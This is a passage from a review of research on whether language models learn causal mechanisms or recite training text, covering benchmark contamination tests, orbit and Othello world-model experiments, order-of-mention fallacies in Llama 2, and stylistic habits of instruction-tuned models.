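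The same paper has evidence that frequency alone does not determine a model's answer. The researchers took 100 true relations from each database and had GPT-4o write situations in which each one holds and situations in which it fails. For example, soaking in a hot spring relaxes people, but not if the water is far too hot. The share of ConceptNet relations that a model accepted changed as follows.

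| Model | No situation given | Favourable situation | Unfavourable situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 79% | 81% | 70% |
| OLMo | 90% | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 66% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 96% | 35% |

BLOOM hardly moved from the usual answer, as expected of a model that is reciting, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o often changed theirs. GPT-4o had the advantage of having written the situations, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. The test is fairly easy, though, because a prompt stating that the bather feels uncomfortable nearly reveals the answer.

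### Tests for memorised benchmarks

Outsiders can still test closed models for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus. They give the model part of a data table or causal graph and ask for the rest. If the model fills in details it could not have worked out by reasoning, it has probably seen the original. Feng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Kıcıman and co-authors in which GPT-4 recovered 61% of the withheld part of a table from the Tübingen pairs. This is evidence that the model's high score on those pairs came from recitation, but it does not prove that the model used the memorised table to answer.

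Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, extended the method to whole causal graphs. They tested models such as GPT-4 on six graphs from BNLearn, an online repository that researchers have used for decades, and on four that experts drew up for recent studies. In one test, the model was given only the dataset's name and had to list its variables. In another, it was also given the variables and had to supply the causal arrows between them. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

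| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the list of variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, respiratory (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, complications (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swedish bus delays (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

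The first column is the better evidence of memorisation, because nobody could deduce every variable of a dataset from the word "Alarm". Someone who knew a little medicine, however, might correctly draw a small graph about cancer without having seen it. Individual scores are erratic. For example, the model listed all of Child's variables from the name alone, but its F1 score fell to 0.11 when the prompt supplied a quarter of them.

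The scores of zero for arrows in the new graphs are harder to interpret. A standard method for getting causal graphs out of language models scored 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. A model can evidently guess some of those arrows from general knowledge, so a zero on the memorisation test may partly reflect how the model responded to that prompt.

The same method scored 0.93 on Asia. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation, which is likely but doesn't explain all of it. The Alzheimer's graph includes every arrow that at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed substantially, so a competent newcomer would lose points too. Combining the model's graph with a statistical analysis of data raised the score to 0.67, which fits the view that recalled knowledge is a useful starting point for causal research. New benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The COVID-19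 graphs have been public since February 2022, so later models may have trained on them, and the researchers recommend collecting new graphs as new models appear.

Some later results show no sign of memorised graphs. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, tested a system in which GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables and then revises it after statistical tests on data. GPT-5.2 made up wrong endings when asked to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind the benchmarks, and it could not name the right paper when given the variables. They then replaced the variable names with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions. The system's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on a set of environmental measurements, but on data from a messaging system it fell from 0.61 to 0.49 in one version and from 0.42 to 0.33 in the other.

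KaPatel and colleagues work for Causify AI, which sells the product that the system belongs to, and no independent researchers took part in these tests. Their result also concerns memory of particular graphs. A model that has never seen the environmental graph was still trained on many statements that sunlight warms the air. It can repeat that fact just as well when the description is reworded, so finding no contamination does not rule out a causal parrot.

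### Events and texts newer than the training data

Researchers can avoid contamination by asking about events that happened after a model's training text ends. *Crab* (2023), by Angelika Romanou and co-authors, does this with questions about causal links between real events. According to Feng and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-4 both did worse on events after January 2022 than on earlier ones. Haoang Chi and co-authors built a question set from fresh texts for *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models: Reality or Mirage?* (2024), and the models again scored clearly lower than on older benchmarks.

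Both results suggest that familiarity had raised the earlier scores. Neither shows by how much, because the new questions can also differ from the old ones in difficulty. Chi and co-authors conclude that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge stored in their parameters and lack humanlike causal reasoning. The lower scores fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a model that reasons moderately well and had answered some of the old questions partly from memory. A fair comparison would need old and new questions that people find equally hard.

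### Documents that show procedures

A model can take more from a corpus than memorized statements. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and co-authors looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining text.

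For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on mostly different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents seldom contained the answer or the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to matter for many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a procedure for solving those problems, such as a formula or a piece of code.

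The finding is compatible with Feng and colleagues' results because the two groups asked different kinds of question. "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" is close to a factual question, and a model can answer it from a sentence it has read. Working out how many jobs a town loses when the minimum wage rises from $18 to $22 is closer to the mathematical problems. Frequency effects on the first kind of question should not be taken as evidence about the second.

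Ruis and co-authors' evidence is limited because influence functions give only estimates, and documents outside the sample may have stated some of the answers. Their problems also had a definite method that textbooks explain. Many causal questions have no such written method, or have several competing methods, and a model could then learn a procedure that oversimplifies, such as always working out job losses from a textbook supply-and-demand diagram.

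### Stories in the corpus

People also explain causes by telling stories. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured how much narrative different parts of Dolma contain in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They define narrative as a structured sequence of events, told by a narrator through somebody's perspective and in a particular setting. They rated passages on 11 dimensions rather than sorting them into stories and non-stories.

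- **Agency** covers how far a passage adopts a character's point of view (which the researchers call focalization), the character's emotions, the character's thoughts, changes in the character's condition, and conflict.
- **Setting** covers how concrete the language is, how firmly the passage places the reader in time and in space, and how much sensory detail it gives.
- **Events** covers whether neighbouring events follow one another in time and whether one causes the other.

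The first nine are ratings from 1 to 5. The last two are each the share of neighbouring pairs of events that have the relation in question. The causal measure is broad, because it also counts an event that only makes the next one possible. In one example, a candidate walks into an interview room and notices the size of the panel, and walking in counts as a cause of noticing. A high score therefore indicates a connected sequence of events, which may not explain why anything works as it does.

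To build the NarraDolma dataset, one researcher annotated 400 passages by hand, and two other people checked part of the work. The team compared three language models' labels with these annotations, chose Google's Gemma, and had it label 25,000 passages. They then trained two much smaller models on Gemma's labels and ran them on about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents. The small model for agency and setting had an average agreement of 0.68 with the human annotations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among the human annotators averaged 0.75 on agency and 0.69 on setting.

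Most of the text scored near the minimum on agency, which requires a character with an inner life. Ratings for setting varied more, since dates and place names are common on the web. Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on point of view and conflict but lower on placing the reader in time. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Text about history scored high on time and low on point of view, while text about crime and law contained plenty of conflict but rarely described what anyone was thinking.

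A developer could not add or remove "narrative" just by changing the share of each source. The standard deviation within a single source was on average 96% of that for the whole collection, and Reddit's was higher than the whole collection's. Adding Reddit would bring in more first-person feeling but less of the connected events and physical setting that also make up a story.

NarraDolma cannot show what fraction of a corpus is narrative, because the researchers drew three-quarters of the passages from those that a classifier had already marked as likely stories. They also left out Dolma's scientific papers, academic abstracts, mathematics and code, where one would expect to find many of the equations and experiments behind causal claims. The dataset therefore cannot be used to compare stories about causes with technical accounts of them.

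Such a comparison would matter because a story usually follows one course of events. A newspaper may report that a café closed after the minimum wage rose and quote the owner, who blames the increase. The report contains a cause, an effect and a person affected, but no information about a similar café in a state where the minimum wage stayed the same. A model trained on many such reports could learn to link events in a plausible order without learning what would have happened without the supposed cause.

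Nobody has yet shown that models inherit narrative biases from their pretraining text. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) suspect that they do in their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, and they point to indirect evidence that invented answers read more like stories than accurate ones do. But they describe how the amount and type of narrative in pretraining affects models' handling of narrative tasks as "largely uninvestigated". Johnson and colleagues also make no claim about effects on models, but they suggest training models on mixtures with different amounts of narrative and comparing the results.

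## Experiments that train models on known data

Counting causal statements in a corpus can't show which of them a model used. Researchers have more control when they generate the training data from a mechanism they chose, because they then know everything the model has seen and the rule that produced it. Feng and colleagues had this advantage when they inserted causal relations between nonsense words, but they tested only whether a model could recall what it was trained on. A harder test is whether a model that predicts its data well has learned the rule that generated them.

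### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict a planet's position but couldn't explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

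They simulated 10 million solar systems of up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' tiny pull on one another. For each system, they listed the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. To turn each coordinate into a token, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% as wide as the distance from the Earth to the sun. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. It had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

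The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last known position, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a small specialised dataset, to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law this force is

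*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The force always points towards the sun. The network received the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own eight planets and had to fill in the rest. A learner that already had something like Newton's law would need only a few examples, but the network's predictions were poor. The planets' masses cannot explain this failure, because the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

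In a larger version of the test, the network predicted the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula found for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
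| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers used a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search found the correct law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

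Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their procedure doesn't support this conclusion. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws from the same test set. If the predictions follow no short formula at all, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each draw. The results are good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but they are not good evidence that it had learned five other laws.

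### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network that fails on it could still have learned most of the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which measures what kind of rule a trained network tends to learn from only a few examples of a new task.

Suppose a network has trained on logs of passengers getting on and off a bus that starts out empty. The number of people aboard is the state of the bus, which is what matters for the future. The logs "on, on, off" and "on" both leave one passenger, while "on, on" leaves two. An experimenter tosses a coin to label each number of passengers red or blue. She fine-tunes the network on the colours of a few logs and tests it on others, then repeats the process with the original network and new coin tosses.

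The probe has two measures.

- **Same state, same answer:** how often the network gives the same colour to two logs that end with the same number of passengers.
- **Different state, different answer:** how often it gives different colours to two logs that end with different numbers.

A network that counts passengers always gives "on, on, off" and "on" the same colour. It gives "on" and "on, on" different colours only about half the time, because the two coin tosses often agree. The researchers rescale both measures so that a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

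Neither measure is enough alone. A network that always output "red" would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. A network that used only the last event would do badly on both, because it would always give "on" and "on, on" the same colour and would often give "on, on, off" a different colour from "on".

An orbit has no countable set of states, so for planets the researchers used a continuous version. They created 100 small tasks, each based on a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

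A planet much lighter than its sun follows practically the same path whatever its mass, so the positions may not have contained enough information to infer the mass. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other. They made the test easier too, by giving the network two labelled points from every orbit it had to complete. The network still did poorly, and the formula for its predicted force was *m*₁/exp(*r*).

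### Othello and legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, each given only as a list of the squares played. The networks' top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time according to the paper's appendix, but about 90% according to its main text.

Here the state is the positions of all the discs, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers ran the probe on these networks and on untrained copies with random parameters.

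| Network | Same board, same answer: untrained | Same board, same answer: trained on games | Different board, different answer: untrained | Different board, different answer: trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

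Training on games made four of the five networks more consistent about identical boards, but it made all five more likely to treat different boards alike.

The researchers' explanation is that two different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network that only has to name a legal move loses nothing by confusing them. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of moves. On the second measure, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for pairs that didn't, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. The explanation can only be partial, because 0.63 is still well below 1.

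Something similar could happen with text. If writers describe towns with one large employer and towns with many employers in much the same way, a model can predict their sentences without distinguishing the two labour markets. The difference would matter only if somebody asked what a higher minimum wage would do.

The networks had nevertheless learned a lot about the board. Other researchers have also read information about the board from the internals of similar networks. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when it had to learn which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% on a question about the top and bottom halves of the board. Yet its probe scores had not improved. A network can therefore score poorly on the probe and still have learned something it can use on new tasks.

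The paper also reports that networks with better probe scores did better on such tasks. It combines the two measures into one ratio and gives the ratio's correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. The scores in its tables show that all three correlations are negative across the ten networks, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme ratio inflates the largest figure, but the correlations remain negative without it. The probe may still measure what its designers intended, but these results don't show that it predicts how useful a network will be.

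### Physics textbooks and built-in assumptions

The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a large language model's training text includes Newton's law many times. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to supply the strength at the rest. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

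Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can solve this easily. In the paper's example prompt, the outcome is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Its squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying that by the outcome gives a constant of about 0.02118. At the last time step, the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66) and the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.02118/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The planet's mass isn't needed, because a single known outcome fixes the constant.

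Most of the models' answers were nevertheless poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers, so a model could make errors even if it had identified the law. Newer models might do better. But the result suggests that even when a law appears many times in a model's training text, the model can fail to apply it to data that isn't labelled as an example of it.

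According to Vafa and colleagues, Pablo Lemos and co-authors recovered the law of gravity from orbits with a different kind of network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They used a graph network, which represents the bodies as points and the forces between them as links. They built Newton's laws of motion into its design, so the network had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance. The result depended on assumptions from outside the data, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead one to expect.

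Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much weaker assumptions are enough. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released and blamed part of its failure on the bins. To an untrained network, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words, so it has to learn from data that they are close together. The released network had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its representations of the bins had an R² of 0.86, and an orbit looked like a few blurred clouds. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on them.

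More data helps, but finer bins require more of it. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding some random noise to the training positions largely cured this.

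The new networks predicted orbits well, but they still didn't calculate forces accurately. This changed when Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. The researchers tested how accurately they could read each kind of quantity from inside the networks.

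| Past positions visible | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's design therefore determined whether it came closer to Newton's forces or Kepler's ellipses. The version closer to Kepler also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy would favour that version, although it captures less of the mechanism. The difference would appear after an intervention, such as the sun suddenly losing a tenth of its mass. The planet would leave its old ellipse, and a network that only continued the curve would be wrong. A network that calculated forces could in principle adjust, an advantage that Liu and colleagues expect but did not test for.

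Their result is also easier to achieve than the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Every simulated sun had the same mass and stayed in the same place, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Reading the force from inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it or would apply it to a new task. The researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. Someone studying a labour market would not know in advance which restriction to impose.

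In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) partly repeated the original experiment. Their network was about the same size and used the same number of bins, but they trained it on only 100,000 systems with one planet each. After seeing 25 true forces on an orbit, it had to predict the direction of the force at other points. They scored it by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34 over 16 orbits. The direction depends only on where the sun is, so unknown masses can't explain this result either.

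The best of nine designs reached 0.54. It predicted positions relative to the sun, and it had an extra training task that linked each planet's movement to changes in the network's internal state. When the researchers doubled the sun's mass without further training, this design scored 0.41 and the plain network 0.27. They trained each design only once, so the ranking is uncertain.

Christou and colleagues also found that a network can predict better while following the physics less well. A component that calculates the planet's next movement from the bodies' relative positions and movements cut the squared error of the forecasts from 0.203 to 0.063, but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61. In a real orbit, angular momentum stays constant because gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun.

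### Order of mention and order of events

Experiments on planets' coordinates can't test the effect of habits of writing, because coordinates contain no explanations. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied models that had already learned from ordinary text. They invented 100 events with names such as "event67" and made a graph showing which events caused which. From the graph they generated sentences about the events' order in time, their places, and what would have happened without one of them. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 36,000 short passages of these sentences, none of which stated a cause directly.

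Afterwards they compared the probabilities the model gave to three statements: that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that there is no causal relation. The original sentences were not in the prompt, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

In the first experiment, every training sentence stated that one event came before another. One model was trained only on sentences like "X preceded Y" and another only on sentences like "Y followed X", which means the same thing. In the test, X was always the true cause of Y.

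| Training sentences | Correct when the test says "X causes Y" | Correct when the test says "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

Both models had learned which name comes first in a sentence and did not use the meaning of the verb. When the training text often mentions event 2 after event 1, a model gives a high probability to any sentence with the names in that order. With test sentences in both orders, the first model chose the true cause only 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, had the same problem. Reversing the order in only 10% of the training sentences reduced the problem.

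Llama 2's tendency to treat the first thing mentioned as the cause may come partly from ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues took 40 well-known causal relations, such as bacteria causing infections, and searched for them in the Pile instead of Llama 2's own corpus, which is not public. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. A model with this tendency would be right somewhat more often than wrong. The search doesn't show that Llama 2 learned this tendency from such text.

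The researchers then mixed both word orders equally and tested four inferences that people find easy. These are the results for the smallest model.

| Training sentences state that | Correct conclusion | Model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.9% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Y would not have happened without X | X caused Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
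| Y would have happened without X | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model could often rule out a cause from time or place, even though no sentence stated that inference. It made almost no use of the counterfactual sentences, which contain the most direct causal information. Larger models did better than chance on the last inference but not on the third. The wording of the counterfactual sentences may have made them unnecessarily hard. One of them states that event84 "has no other causes" and then that it would still happen without event33, which would confuse many human readers too.

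Mixing the word orders revealed a different error. The models often inferred that X caused Y just because X happened first, a mistake known as the post hoc fallacy. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it doesn't, the smallest model chose the first 71% of the time. Larger models were more prone to the fallacy. A newspaper story in which a café closes after the minimum wage rises could lead to the same inference.

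A weakness of this part of the experiment is that X really did cause Y in every pair the researchers tested. The models were wrong to infer causation from evidence about time alone, but their answers were true. A better test would include pairs in which one event came before the other without causing it. When the researchers added explicit statements that some events cause others and some don't, the model more often answered that the remaining pairs were unrelated. The researchers count this as correcting the fallacy, but the model's more cautious answers were false, since those pairs were causal too.

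Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states explicitly. Their results support this fairly well for Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the numbered events in the experiment, like Feng and colleagues' nonsense words, prevent the model from using anything else it has learned.

### Learning strategies and unstated facts

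Other training experiments have had more positive results. The theory of causal inference leaves open whether a model trained only on data from others' experiments could learn to experiment itself. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and co-authors found that such a model can. According to Joshi and colleagues, Lampinen's team trained models from scratch on passive data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers from an earlier corpus. The models learned strategies that also worked on causal structures they hadn't seen in training.

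For example, suppose a model trains on records of electricians facing panels of unlabelled switches. Each electrician tries every switch in turn, notes which one lights the lamp, and uses that switch from then on. The correct switch varies from panel to panel, so remembering old answers doesn't help the model predict the end of a record, but learning the rule that the electrician will use whichever switch worked does. A model that has learned this rule can try the switches on a new panel and find the right one.

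This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records describe interventions and the model makes its own on the new panel. It has learned how to find out which switch works without prior knowledge of the wiring. The method works only if the model can act and see the result.

A language model may also learn facts that no single document contains. Vafa and colleagues cite *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and co-authors, as evidence that language models can infer hidden information from scattered pieces of training data and use it in other tasks. Such inference goes beyond recitation, which weakens Zečević and colleagues' conjecture about where correct causal answers come from.

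The mountain towns illustrate such an inference. Suppose a thousand documents each give the altitude and average temperature of one town, and none compares two towns or mentions a trend. If a model trained on them could give the rough rate at which temperature falls with altitude, it would have combined the documents to infer a trend that none of them contains. It could then estimate the temperature of a town at an altitude that none of them mentions.

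This finding is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' seemingly opposite result that Llama 2 made little use of what the counterfactual sentences implied. Models can combine some kinds of scattered information and miss others, and a shortcut such as word order can interfere when it fits the training data equally well.

The ability to infer an unstated pattern is also not enough to infer a cause. A model trained on a thousand documents about chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates could use that ability to learn only that the two are correlated.

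## Measurements of style and storytelling in model output

Training a model on invented events can show whether it learns the order in which text mentions things, but it shows little about the habits of the assistants most people use. To study those habits, researchers often give a model the opening of a human-written text, ask it to continue, and compare its continuation with the original. Both continuations share a topic, genre and opening, so a consistent difference in style must come from the model or from how the researchers prompted it.

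### Rates of grammatical features and words

The linguist Douglas Biber listed countable features of English that vary between kinds of writing, such as hedging phrases, passives and word length. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, counted 66 of these features in academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. All six models produced usable text for 8,290 of the originals. These are some of the results for GPT-4o.

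| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate, with the human rate as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The café closed, *leaving ten people without work*. | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | *That the café closed* surprised nobody. | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | the *closure* of the café | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | *owners and workers* | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | The café *was sold*. | about 0.5 |

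GPT-4o used passives without an agent less often than people do. These passives leave out who acted, but nominalisations can too. For example, "The closure of the café led to job losses" gives a cause and an effect without identifying who decided to close the café.

The differences in vocabulary are larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. Such ratios can mislead when a word is rare. One version of Llama 3 used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times. "Tapestry", however, appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, so its high ratio reflects widespread use.

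A classifier that used only the 66 features could typically tell any one model's texts from human ones with 93–98% accuracy. The differences seem to be smaller in scientific writing, perhaps because it is already dense with nouns. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model based on style had an AUC of 0.65, so given one text of each kind, it would rank them correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

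### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the base models used most features at rates close to the human ones. All the instruction-tuned models, by contrast, used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. If these habits were averages of the training corpus, the base models should have had them too. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

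A simpler classifier, which considers each feature separately, still identified the base models' texts with about 75% accuracy, so these models did not write exactly like people. But many familiar chatbot habits appear to be patterns that post-training selects and amplifies.

Even a mild preference among raters could have this effect. Several common methods of post-training aim for a model in which

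new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the answer's score, based on what raters prefer, and *β* determines how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a base model uses an ornate phrase in one answer out of 200, and answers with the phrase score 1 point higher. With *β* = 0.2, the odds of using the phrase rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it then appears in about 43% of answers. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-4o acquired its taste for "tapestry". But they show how a model can take a phrase from its corpus without taking the frequency from there.

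Other corpora mostly support this account. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) collects continuations that models from five companies wrote for 500 British English texts and 676 Czech ones. The phrase "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the English model texts and never in the human ones. The human corpus has only about a million words, so it could easily miss an uncommon phrase, but the shorter "testament to" was also about 30 times as frequent in the model texts. The longer phrase was rare or absent in base models and appeared in instruction-tuned models from different companies. The paper suggests that it spread when developers trained new models on text written by older ones.

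Their companion paper, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), combines Biber's features into six dimensions. One of them, for example, runs from storytelling to writing that tells no story. On each dimension, a model's score is

average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human parts

The division allows for changes in people's style over the course of a text. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. Its continuations were about as close to the human ones as the second part of a human text is to the first.

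However, this score compares only averages. If half the human texts scored 10 on a dimension and half scored −10, a model whose texts all scored 0 would get a perfect result, even though its texts had no variety on that dimension.

The Czech results show that the pretraining corpus still matters. No base model wrote usable Czech reliably, so Milička and colleagues could not properly compare base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models also moved further from human style than they did in English. The best Czech score was close to 40, and even the worst English scores were only slightly higher. The two scales differ somewhat, because the Czech one combines eight dimensions and uses more texts, but the models probably did worse in Czech because they were trained on much less of it.

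Some of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models in the English comparison may also come from the prompt. Base models continue a text without being told to, but instruction-tuned models need an instruction, or they may summarise the text or answer questions about it. The prompt can change the style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to GPT-4o's than to its own with a short prompt.

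Post-training also doesn't give every model the same style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six models formed six distinct clusters on a map of stylistic similarity. These separate clusters would be hard to explain if every model reproduced the average of much the same web text, though the companies' corpora also differ.

### Variety within and between texts

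A model can match human averages and still write the same way every time, so researchers also measure diversity. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, borrowed two measures from ecology, where they describe the mix of species in a habitat. If *pᵢ* is the share of construction *i* among all the constructions in a set of texts, then

Shannon index = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

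Simpson index = 1 − Σ *pᵢ*²

The Simpson index is the probability that two constructions picked at random are of different kinds. With four constructions at 25% each, the Shannon index is 1.39 and the Simpson index is 0.75. If one construction makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the indices fall to 0.94 and 0.48.

Gude and colleagues compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. The older models were base models from 2023, and the newer ones were instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The journalists used a greater variety of sentence constructions than any model, and the older models used a greater variety than the newer ones. But the older models used a greater variety of lexical types, which are grammatical kinds of word such as "verb that takes an object", than both the journalists and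 the newer models.

Sentence length also became more uniform. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' sentences and 35–39% of the older models', but only 1–4% of the newer models'.

The decline fits the idea that post-training narrows style, but the study cannot establish the cause because the two generations of models also differ in their training data and often in size. In addition, only the newer models received an instruction to write one paragraph of several sentences.

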